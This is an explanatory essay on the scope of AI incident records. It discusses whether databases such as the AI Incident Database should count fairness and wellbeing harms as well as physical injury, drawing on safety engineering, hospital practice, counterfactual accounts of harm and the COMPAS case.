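# What an AI failure record should count: physical safety, fairness and wellbeing

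## What an AI failure record is and what it is for

An AI failure record is an organised collection of events in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems caused harm or nearly did. Non-profit groups, universities and an intergovernmental body publish such records, while regulators and companies keep others confidential. An entry in a public archive usually gives a date, a short account of what happened, the organisations that built and ran the system, the people harmed, and links to sources. The records are meant to let people who build, buy, regulate or study AI systems learn from failures they did not witness. Record keepers disagree about which failures to include. Some count mainly death, injury and catastrophe, while others also count discrimination, psychological harm, lost rights and lost money.

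In this field, an AI incident is the event itself, and an incident report is a document about it, such as a news article or court filing. One incident can have many reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the best-known public archive, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026 (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026), or about four reports per incident.

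### The models: aviation and software security

The AIID opened in November 2020. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced it, names two older records as the database's inspiration.

The American database of air accidents and incidents records both accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, and incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. McGregor gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them while they are putting it out. The database combines flight log data with the findings of expert investigators, and users can search it by weather, aircraft, operator or phase of flight. McGregor gives this practice part of the credit for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, though it is hard to tell from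 that figure how much of the improvement would have come without a shared record.

The other model is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public list of known software weaknesses that had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. Its main purpose is to give each weakness a single number, so that software makers and security researchers can be sure they mean the same flaw. Other tools build on these numbers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for instance, attaches severity ratings to them. The CVE list serves every industry that runs software, which made it a closer match for AI than an airline database.

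The AIID copied only part of each model. It assigns numbers to events, whereas the CVE list numbers software flaws, which can be listed before anyone has exploited them. The AIID uses aviation's word "incident" but drops aviation's distinction between accidents and incidents, so a fatal crash and a narrow escape both count as incidents. Its evidence is also thinner than aviation's. The air database has investigators' findings, while the AIID began with documents from the popular, trade and academic press.

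### The founding paper and its intended users

Before 2020 a few individuals kept lists of AI failures on Google Docs and GitHub. McGregor complained that a developer worried about a particular product had to page through links hoping to find something relevant, and that companies went on repeating one another's mistakes. The AIID was meant to answer the question "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system?" McGregor described its contents as events in which intelligent systems had caused "safety, fairness, or other real world problems".

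That last phrase is very broad, and the comparison with aviation explains why. Airliners share one well-defined operating context. They take off, cruise and land, so the designers of a database can decide beforehand which facts about a flight to record. AI systems share no such context, because people can apply the same broad family of techniques to almost anything, including ranking job applicants, steering a car or translating a social media post. McGregor concluded that an AI archive would have to absorb settings, technologies and failures that nobody had foreseen, and so designed the AIID to be easy to extend. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* adds that computer scientists and philosophers have never settled what counts as AI, so the database's editors work from a set of rules that grows with the cases. The archive's *About* page calls the first thousand or so reports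 "intentionally broad". Its examples are a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a stock market "flash crash", and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person.

Institutional politics probably also played a part. The AIID began as a project of the Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies and has both company and civil society representatives on its board. Its members found it hard to agree on norms. In 2018 a working group could not agree whether to endorse a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, because some members objected to anyone improving computer vision for use on people at all. An organisation this divided was in no position to issue an official ranking of harms. McGregor's solution was to record the events and let outside groups add their own taxonomies (sets of categories), so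 that a fairness organisation could tag cases of racial bias and a consultancy could tag the same cases by industry.

The paper describes four kinds of user: product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. In its fullest example of how a search is meant to help, the risk officer of a social network that is about to launch automatic translation searches the archive for "translate" and finds 40 reports. They include an incident in which translation software turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", leading to the user's arrest. The officer learns from the reports that no technical fix available in 2020 could rule out such an error, but that the company can reduce the danger by, for example, clearly labelling the text as a machine translation.

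In McGregor's examples, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children finds that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos. An engineer building a self-driving car finds a case from China in which an image recognition system mistook a picture of a woman on the side of a bus for the woman herself and exposed her to public shaming as a jaywalker. As McGregor tells them, these events involved no bodily injury. A record limited to physical safety would have left them out, including the jaywalking case, which McGregor wanted engineers to build into a car's safety tests.

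Researchers, by contrast, were expected to use the archive to track failures across a whole population of systems, for example how the rate of incidents involving policing changes over time. The aviation precedent is less encouraging for this use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation safety, warns against using the reports to estimate how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend. Trends drawn from an archive that depends on what journalists choose to cover call for at least as much caution. These four users were a forecast made in 2020, and evidence about who actually consults such records came later.

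### Three kinds of harm

Physical safety harm means death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. In December 2025, a driverless taxi struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, and the city suspended the service. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the event among those the AIID added that summer.

Fairness harm occurs when a person or group gets worse treatment, or a higher error rate, because of who they are. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental tool to score job applicants and trained it on a decade of résumés, most of them reportedly from men. The tool allegedly showed gender bias in its rankings, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems*.

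Wellbeing harm covers psychological distress, humiliation, dependence and other damage to how a person's life goes, with or without bodily injury. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included the case of an Australian patient who agreed to let an AI system transcribe a medical appointment. The system reportedly falsely wrote in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The news report describes her as devastated.

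These kinds of harm overlap. A wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match deprives a person of liberty and causes distress, and it is also a fairness harm if the software makes such errors more often for one group than for another. A broad record may also cover harms outside these three, such as the financial loss, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement found in the larger archives.

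### Four ways to narrow a record

A record's scope is the rule for which events it includes. The most disputed part of this rule is the type of harm, but a record's keepers can also limit the scope by severity, by whether the harm has happened yet, and by which systems and actors they cover. These choices are independent, so a record could cover only bodily harm but include near misses, or cover every type of harm but only from the most powerful models.

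A severity threshold sets how bad an event must be to count. The public archives set a low threshold. Laws tend to set a higher one, and an early version of New York's RAISE Act set it at the death or serious injury of 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. Severity is easy to confuse with type of harm, because people often think of physical harm as grave and other harm as slight. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* keeps the two separate by rating each incident in 13 categories of harm, including psychological harm, on the same five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

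Definitions differ most plainly over harm that has not happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions used by archives, the OECD and several laws, and finds that some include potential harm while much of the policy-oriented wording requires actual harm. A near harm is a middle case in which harm was about to occur and something outside the system prevented it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts near harms as incidents and files a known risk with no particular event as an "issue". The OECD calls a potential harm a "hazard" and sometimes applies the term broadly. On 2 December 2026, its monitor listed as a hazard some interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI might lead to human extinction.

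Limiting which systems and actors a record covers can exclude just as much. A record may cover only the most capable models, or extend beyond AI to ordinary algorithms. It may also leave out deliberate misuse, on the view that fraud is the fraudster's act rather than a software failure. The AIID includes misuse. Of the 148 incidents it added between May and July 2026, Atherton placed 27 under scams, impersonation and fraud, the largest group.

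### The main records today

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, now runs the AIID. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* shows that incident numbers had reached at least 1836 by late November 2026. There may be slightly fewer separate incidents, because editors retire duplicates.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is independent of government and industry. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, and it records public controversies as well as incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged its entries with those of the AIID and counted 2,872 distinct incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026.

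The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs by far the largest public collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software gathers these from international news, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Many entries therefore describe events in which no harm has yet occurred. In April, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reported that the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues screened its entries for actual harm, grouped those about the same event, and set aside any already in the AIID or AIAAIC, which left 6,129 incidents.

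The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AIID (1,600 as of November 2026) and uses a language model to classify each by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. Adding its total to the AIID's would count the same events twice.

Confidential reports to regulators are the remaining group and the hardest to count. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities. Allmendinger and colleagues note that it does not require them to report these incidents to the public.

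### The question and the evidence

Should a failure record include unfair treatment and damaged wellbeing alongside injury and destruction, and what does it gain or lose by doing so? Part of the answer is conceptual, because an archive is a list of events, and a slight bias spread over thousands of job applications does not look much like a crash. Individual cases can show what a record of physical harm alone would have missed. Whether the wider boundary is workable depends on editors, particularly on whether two of them reach the same decision about the same case. Comparing counts made under rival definitions shows how far the apparent pattern of AI harm is a product of the definition. Reporting laws are a useful comparison because legislators have had to commit themselves to exact and often narrower wording. Studies of who consults the records, and for what, bear most directly on McGregor's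 original purpose, which was to help people avoid failures.

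## The case for a broad definition, and the case against

The simplest argument for a broad record starts from McGregor's purpose for the AIID, which is to stop failures from recurring. People can guard against a past failure only if they can find out about it. AI systems now in use injure some people, treat some unfairly and cause others distress, so the record must hold all of these failures. McGregor adds that an employee who wants a product team to fix something can send the team a link to a documented case, and after that nobody on the team can plead ignorance. Such a link is as useful for a biased hiring tool as for a faulty car.

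The premises are hard to dispute, but they are not enough to support the conclusion. Taken literally, the argument would admit every wrong answer from a chatbot, so it needs a threshold, and none is given. It also shows only that developers of hiring tools should be able to read about earlier hiring tools somewhere, not necessarily in the same record as car crashes. And it assumes that readers can learn from an entry. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and rail, and judged that the public AI databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. The argument is best read as a presumption that every type of harm should be included unless someone gives a reason to leave it out, either that its recurrence matters less or that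 somebody else is recording it well enough.

### What safety engineers count as a loss

System safety engineering defines its subject more broadly than freedom from injury, a narrower definition that would leave unfairness to some other field. It traces accidents to the whole arrangement of machines, operators, managers and regulators, while older methods look for the part that broke. One of its main methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018) sets out in four steps. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then model the system as control loops, in which a person or a program issues commands and receives feedback. Next they ask how each command could lead to a loss, for instance because the controller gives it at the wrong time or not at all. Finally they work out why that might happen.

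The first step sets the scope by identifying losses. According to the handbook, a loss involves something of value to stakeholders. Its examples include death, injury, property damage and pollution, but also damaged reputation, leaked information and any other loss "unacceptable to the stakeholders". Analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. Rising and Leveson (2018), writing in a space safety journal, define safety as "freedom from undesired and unplanned loss events".

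The argument for a broad definition starts from the engineers' definition of an accident as an event that causes a loss stakeholders find unacceptable. People whom an AI system judges, sorts or advises are stakeholders, and they find discrimination and humiliation unacceptable. Events that cause these harms are therefore accidents and belong in an accident record. Some analysts already work this way. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check whether AI systems meet ethical requirements, lists loss of fairness alongside loss of assets. In an example from *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a city that uses an algorithm to decide who may receive welfare benefits could name wrongful denial of benefits as the loss to prevent.

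Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, defend the premise about stakeholders. They criticise an influential 2016 definition, under which an AI accident happens when a system built for a designer's purpose produces harmful and unexpected results. Accidents are then judged by what the designer wanted. Raji and Dobbe point to a class action over the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations. The company's pursuit of that goal harmed subscribers by exposing their private viewing records. They conclude that anyone judging an accident must consider its effects on a wider set of stakeholders. Their argument supports counting more people's losses, but it doesn't settle which kinds of loss to count.

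System safety engineering can count social harm in principle, but in practice it mostly has not. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to several AI systems and found that the first step needed "a substantive reinterpretation", because analysts had traditionally looked for loss of life and damage to property or the environment. The researchers had to draw on another field, value-sensitive design, before their lists included such things as loss of diversity. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also observes that engineers generally assume harm to be physical and life-critical. The handbook lets management define the losses, rank them, and explicitly exclude some, so its definition permits a broad record without requiring one. The definition also permits far too much, since the handbook's sample list includes loss of customer satisfaction, which would fill a failure archive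 with customer complaints.

The engineering literature shows that a method built for crashes and explosions can be applied to other kinds of harm. According to the handbook, the modelling and the analysis of commands stay the same whether the concern is safety, security or privacy, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same method to the most capable models. It is less certain how well the method works on social harm. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer used an example from surgery to explain STPA and one about a car tyre to explain an older technique, failure mode and effects analysis. Each explanation took about five minutes, and the discussion of each technique took about ten. They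 concluded that both techniques could give work on these risks a useful structure. But the participants had no expertise in safety engineering and were giving first impressions, so the study is evidence that the idea appeals to practitioners and offers little evidence about whether it prevents harm.

Some doubts about a broad definition come from people who care about social harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether describing such harm in the vocabulary of safety engineering would lose the detail that activists and researchers value. A record keeper can reduce that risk by storing the narrative and source documents alongside the categories.

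### Shared causes

A better engineering argument for a broad definition is that the same flaw can cause injury in one product and discrimination in another. Suppose a company trains an image recognition model on very few pictures of wheelchair users. In a car, the model may fail to recognise a wheelchair user on a crossing. In software that watches students during online exams, it may flag a wheelchair user's movements as cheating. If the exam software fails first, a record limited to injuries will omit the failure, and the engineers building the car will miss a warning they could have had before anyone was run over. McGregor's case of the woman wrongly shamed for jaywalking is a similar example.

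*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such overlaps. Leveson distinguishes three levels of cause. The lowest level consists of the events that directly produce the loss, such as an explosion. The middle level consists of the conditions that produced those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a reading. The highest level consists of systemic causes, such as complacency, pressure to keep production going, and poor learning from earlier incidents. Preventing systemic causes does the most good because they lead to many different losses across an organisation or industry, whereas the events are usually unique to one accident.

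The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates the three levels. According to Raji and Dobbe, the software in an Uber test car did not identify a woman crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. A company that does not look at its own monitoring data could just as easily miss that its hiring software rejects women.

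That last step, however, is an inference that Leveson's evidence does not establish. Her cases, such as refinery explosions and chemical releases, show that systemic causes recur among physical disasters. A broad record could help to show whether the same causes commonly lead to discrimination in one firm and injury in another.

The argument also works only if entries identify causes, and press reports often leave them out. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by people who edit and study the AIID, describes a taxonomy that sorts incidents by the system's goal, method and technical failure, regardless of the harm. This taxonomy is the right tool for finding common causes, and it marks each cause as known or only potential. When the paper was written, it covered 188 of more than 750 incidents. Paeth and colleagues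 also note that many incidents in the archive involve no technical failure. For example, someone who makes a deepfake (a synthetic video or recording of a real person) to deceive voters is using software that works as intended. The common-cause argument is therefore strongest for recording a system's mistakes about people and much weaker for recording deliberate misuse.

### Whom a narrow record leaves out

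One argument for a broad definition is that a record limited to physical injury would miss the harm least likely to come to light another way. Some harm from AI falls mainly on people with little money, legal protection or access to journalists, and much of it is not physical. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A record that left out such harm would give a distorted picture of who is harmed by AI's mistakes.

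Raji and Dobbe supply some evidence for the premise about power. American law gives unusually strong protection to records of what people watch, so Netflix's subscribers could sue. Young people compulsively attached to their screens had no comparable law to protect them, and Raji and Dobbe found that their troubles had not yet had much influence on corporate decisions. Research on hospitals offers similar evidence. In *Tackling disrespect in health care*, Entwistle and co-authors suggest that disrespect may be both more common and more harmful among already marginalised groups. Their example is that staff in the United Kingdom often ignore Black and Asian women's concerns during pregnancy and childbirth, and that these women are much more likely than white women to die.

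The same example complicates the argument, because people with little power also suffer a great deal of physical harm. A broad definition also does little for them if nobody hears about their cases, and an archive that draws on the press will miss cases the press doesn't cover. The remedy is to take reports from more people. Wei and Heim note that in the United States, information about pesticide poisoning comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments, because each group sees only part of the problem. A wider scope would let an AI archive accept comparable reports about unfair treatment, but somebody would still have to collect them.

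### The precedent from medicine

Hospitals have had much the same argument about their own records. Sokol-Hessner, Folcarelli and Sands (2015), in *Emotional harm from disrespect*, described two events that were not injuries in the usual sense and were of a kind that hospitals did not systematically track. In one, a woman in hospital with complications of cancer phoned her specialist, who was unavailable, and a colleague reading from her file said that the cancer was untreatable, which nobody had told her before. In the other, a hospital gave a funeral home the wrong body, and the home embalmed it before the hospital called to explain.

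The three, who worked at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, argued that such events were preventable harm and that hospitals should treat them as they treat physical harm. They compared these events to bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins), which doctors once accepted as an unfortunate complication and now commonly prevent. Under their proposal, staff would log the telephone call in the hospital's existing system for adverse events, under "disrespectful communication", and rate it as severe because nobody could undo it. Investigators would then look for causes, which might include the doctor's training, the computer system and how teams passed on information. The hospital would publish all severe preventable cases.

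To keep the categories manageable, they classified events by what staff did, because damage to someone's dignity is hard to define and a hospital can change behaviour. For severity, they advised starting with cases that patients, families and staff all agreed were severe.

Their own hospital acted on the idea. In 2007 it had set a goal of eliminating all preventable harm by the start of 2012, and it tracked disrespect as part of monitoring its performance, according to Shannon (2017) in *Place emotional harms on par with physical ones*. It set up a process similar to the one for physical harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Beth Israel aims to prevent emotional harm to patients*. The idea then spread beyond Boston. For *A Road Map for Advancing the Practice of Respect in Health Care* (2018), Sokol-Hessner, Folcarelli and colleagues consulted experts from different disciplines over several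 rounds to reach a consensus. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Embracing Respect and Dignity as The Next Frontier in Preventing Patient Harm* (2018) explains that the six resulting recommendations address emotional, psychological, social and financial harm. In March 2020, Folcarelli and Sokol-Hessner still presented the approach as novel in *Harm from Disrespect*, which suggests that it had not become routine.

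So a hospital can run such a record, but it is unclear whether the record reduces disrespect. The hospital's chief quality officer told Shannon that the 2007 goal had led to substantial advances in patient safety, but the goal covered every kind of preventable harm, so the remark doesn't show what recording disrespect achieved. An AI archive would also have less to work with. Its editors usually have a newspaper article, whereas a hospital can interview its own staff and read its own files. This hospital also had a standard for judging complaints, because it had been giving patients a written statement of their rights since 1972.

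Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle give the most careful response to the proposal in *Patient Safety and the Question of Dignitary Harms* (2023). They first ask whether humiliating someone harms them. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defines harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests, and he counts shame, anger and embarrassment only as offences. If months of fear end in a breakdown, only the breakdown counts as harm on his account. Humiliation would then sometimes lead to harm but would not be a harm in itself, unless people have an interest in equal moral standing that it damages directly. Mitchell and colleagues think that some affronts to dignity qualify as preventable harm caused by health care.

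They deny that this settles what patient safety should cover. Patient safety is a practical field with its own staff, methods and history, and a more coherent definition of harm would not necessarily make any patient safer. They would include affronts to dignity only if doing so helps prevent such affronts and does not make other harm harder to prevent. In the long run they favour expansion, partly because they see little hope of separating disrespect that leads to medical errors from other disrespect. Their condition also suits AI records. A record keeper who accepts that discrimination and distress are real harms still has to ask whether recording them makes other harms harder to prevent.

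### Objections about who reports, and to whom

Some objections to a broad definition concern the duty to report or the number of records, so they don't settle which events a public archive should hold.

One objection to a broad definition is that courts and equality bodies already count discrimination. They can demand documents, hear both sides and reach a finding, whereas an archive repeats allegations from the news. Existing practice partly supports this objection, since Wei and Heim found that most incident reporting systems do not take reports of both safety incidents and rights violations. They suggest this is partly because people, rather than technical systems, used to cause most rights violations. That reason applies less as software makes more of the decisions.

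The objection would also count against aviation accident databases, since coroners already count deaths and courts already hear injury claims, yet nobody concludes that aviation can do without one. Courts decide whether a defendant is liable to a particular claimant, and they do not arrange their judgments so that an engineer can find every case in which the same kind of model made the same kind of mistake. Many wellbeing harms give no grounds for a legal claim, and job applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to bring one. Duplication does matter for compulsory reports, since a company should not have to tell three agencies the same thing. The US Coast Guard runs a centre that accepts reports of many kinds, from chemical spills to railway accidents, and forwards each to the responsible agency. A regulator could handle AI incidents the same way, sending discrimination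 claims to an equality body and crash reports to a transport agency.

A more serious worry is that firms will not cooperate with a record that exposes them to blame. The people who know most about why a system failed usually work for the company that built it. A company can describe a crash as an accident, but reporting discrimination may mean admitting that it broke the law. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely succeed both in helping people learn from failures and in holding companies to account, because the threat of punishment discourages candour. NASA's aviation reporting scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. It removes names, and the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions.

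The history of such schemes supports a narrow scope less than it first appears to. American railways copied the aviation scheme, with NASA again in charge, and only 23 of 800 companies joined, even though the scheme was about physical safety. Car defects are also a matter of physical safety, yet Wei and Heim recount inquiries in which manufacturers denied defects and gave regulators misleading answers. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same fault it had denied. Companies seem to fear punishment and bad publicity, and a pedestrian's death brings both. The objection is a good reason to keep a confidential channel for voluntary reports separate from any system that leads to penalties. It has little force against a public archive built from published sources, because the archive doesn't need a company's consent to list an event.

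There is also a case for specialised registers, because one form cannot serve every investigator well. An investigator of car crashes wants to know speed, weather and road layout, while an investigator of hiring software wants to know who applied and who got an interview. Paeth and colleagues, who work on a general archive, see an opportunity for registers with expertise in one kind of incident, and cite a database of political deepfakes as an example. Older industries also divide up their reporting. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

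Specialists probably do keep better records within their field, but some harms span more than one. Wei and Heim give the example of a discriminatory output that results in physical harm, which belongs in two registers and may end up in neither. A new kind of harm has no register until someone sets one up, and separate registers make common causes harder to see. The two approaches could be combined on the model of the CVE list, with a general archive that gives each event a number and specialised registers that attach detailed records to that number. The objection would then justify limiting what the specialised registers include, while the general archive could stay broad.

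### Objections about what enters the record

The objection that people disagree about values is harder to answer. Almost everyone agrees that a broken leg is an injury, but people disagree about whether an algorithm that rejects more women than men is unfair, because they disagree about what fairness requires. If editors record such a case as a harm, they appear to have taken a side, and readers on the other side may stop trusting the entries about physical injuries too. Paeth and colleagues concede that intangible harm often depends on social norms and culture, and that it is hard to be certain it occurred. Trained annotators applying the same taxonomy never entirely agreed. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, where deciding whether someone suffered an affront to dignity may require knowing what the staff intended and how the patient understood it.

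McGregor's decision to leave taxonomies to outside groups partly answers the objection, because when one group labels an incident as racial bias, nobody else has to agree. McGregor also pointed out that physical disasters are disputed too. The archive includes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and people still disagree about how far technology or human factors were to blame.

This reply works for labels but not for admission, because editors must decide which allegations are serious enough to include before a taxonomy can sort them. Disagreements over scope are also harder to tolerate than disagreements over labels. Sidhu and colleagues observe that several taxonomies can exist side by side because they answer different questions, while conflicting definitions cause friction because in law the definition determines who has obligations. However, admitting only physical harm is also a value judgment.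 It means that a bruise counts and a wrongful accusation of fraud does not, which many people would dispute. The sensible response is probably a written standard of evidence for intangible harm, such as a formal complaint, a regulator's finding or a documented consequence. The Boston hospital's advice to begin with cases that all parties consider severe would also help.

The remaining objection is that a broad record makes the warnings of rare catastrophes harder to find. If an AI system ever contributes to thousands of deaths, there may have been only a few small warnings, all easy to miss. An analyst who has to read through deepfakes, chatbot insults and online scams may not find them in time. Experience elsewhere gives this fear some basis. Wei and Heim warn that reports of doubtful value can overwhelm a reporting system if its threshold is too low, and that ordinary product complaints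 can do the same.

However, limiting the type of harm is a poor way to reduce the volume, because the record would include every scraped bumper but exclude a wrongful imprisonment. A severity threshold would address the objection better, but warnings of a catastrophe are usually minor events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A threshold high enough to remove the scams would also remove most of the near misses that an analyst might have learned from.

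Labels largely solve the problem for people searching the record. Editors can rate the severity of each entry, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker does, and a reader worried about catastrophe can filter out the rest. Filtering doesn't reduce the editors' work, because they have to read, check and write up each event before anyone can filter it. The AIID's largest recent group of additions was scams, impersonation and fraud. If work on these delays the entry about a near miss at a power station, a broad definition is hindering the prevention of other harm, and Mitchell and colleagues would not expand a field under that condition. The objection therefore does bear on what enters the record, but it should be directed at repetition, which editors can deal with without excluding any type of harm. The AIID's editors have proposed filing an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident when the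 same system causes similar harm in the same way. Repeated frauds with one voice-cloning tool would then each take editors far less time than the first.

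## When unfairness or distress counts as an event

Frauds and car crashes are easy to record as separate events. Each fraud has a victim, a date and a sum of money lost, so an editor can file a repeated fraud as a variant of an earlier one. Much unfairness and distress is harder to divide into separate events. A hiring tool may reject slightly too many women over three years even though no single rejection looks wrong, and a person may come to depend on a chatbot so gradually that nobody can say when the harm began. An archive of events can list such cases, but its editors first have to decide who was worse off, and compared with what.

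### Harm as a comparison

Under the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. A crash that breaks a pedestrian's leg clearly meets this definition, because the leg would otherwise be whole.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the definition into a formula and uses a medical example to show why one is needed. Suppose a disease kills half of the people who catch it without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, about 800 survive under either treatment. But treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills about 200 people, about 100 of whom would have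 survived untreated.

In plain notation, the harm an action does to a person is the average, over everything that might have happened otherwise, of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U(actual) is how well off the person is now and U(default) is how well off they would have been under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The zero keeps one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image, and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the whole difference in expected wellbeing between the action and the default. Both treatments save a net 300 lives per 1,000 patients. Treatment 1 saves 300 people and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 400 and kills 100 who would have lived.

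A trial that counted only survivors would find no difference between the two treatments. Working out the harm requires both the outcome figures and a causal model of how the drug and the disease act. Even a doctor who knew that treatment 2 had killed 100 people who would otherwise have lived could not tell from the 200 death certificates which people those were.

### Where the but-for test struggles

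In the everyday version of this comparison, the but-for test, we ask whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The AIID's editors use a practical form of this test. It gives odd answers when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a nearby rebel camp. The rebels were about to attack and would have killed all the refugees. The but-for test therefore implies that the drone did not harm the refugees, which is hard to believe. The same problem could arise in hiring if a biased program rejected an applicant whom an equally biased manager would have rejected the next day.

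Beckers and colleagues deal with such cases by holding some facts fixed. The rebels did not in fact kill anyone, because the bomb fell first. If that fact stays fixed and only the bomb is removed, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. On the resulting definition, an action x harms a person when two conditions hold:

1. U(o) < d, where o is the actual outcome and d is a "default utility", the level of wellbeing that serves as the standard of comparison.
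2. For some alternative action x′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′, so that U(o) < U(o′).

Richens and colleagues reply that this finds harm where there is none. In their counterexample, an officer sees a soldier drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the analyst holds fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Richens and colleagues prefer to let the analyst choose which chains of cause and effect to count, and Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to shape the result. An editor would still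 need to use judgement with either approach.

People also disagree about which baseline to compare the actual outcome with. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human reading, which would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital argues that using the more accurate system was the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy.

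A physical injury can raise the same difficulty. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a much worse collision with a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. The self-driving car's manufacturer compares the swerve with doing nothing, while Bob insists that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. They disagree about who or what is to blame, but both accept that Bob is hurt, whereas people can disagree about whether unfairness has left anyone worse off.

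Failing to help someone is usually different from harming them. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues account for this difference with the default utility. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to have none. An American waiter expects a tip, so a customer who leaves nothing harms him, but the same customer would do no harm in a European country where tips are unusual. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm by subtracting the actual utility from either the default utility or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower. If the customary tip is 20%, a customer who could have left 20% but leaves 5% harms the waiter by 15% of the bill.

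Many complaints about AI resemble the waiter's. An advertising system that never shows a woman ads for well-paid jobs takes away nothing she already had. Whether it harms her depends on whether she was entitled to an equal chance of seeing them. That is a question about fairness, so an editor has to judge what is fair in order to apply the definition of harm.

### A bias that no single case shows

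Some unfair treatment is obvious from one case, such as an arrest after a false facial recognition match, but other unfairness appears only when someone compares groups. The best-known example of the second kind is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software sold by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

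ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' scores from 2013 and 2014 with whether they were arrested for a new offence within two years. It treated any score above "low" as a flag. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not arrested again (45%), but 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who were not (23%). The opposite error was more common among white defendants, since COMPAS had rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of black reoffenders.

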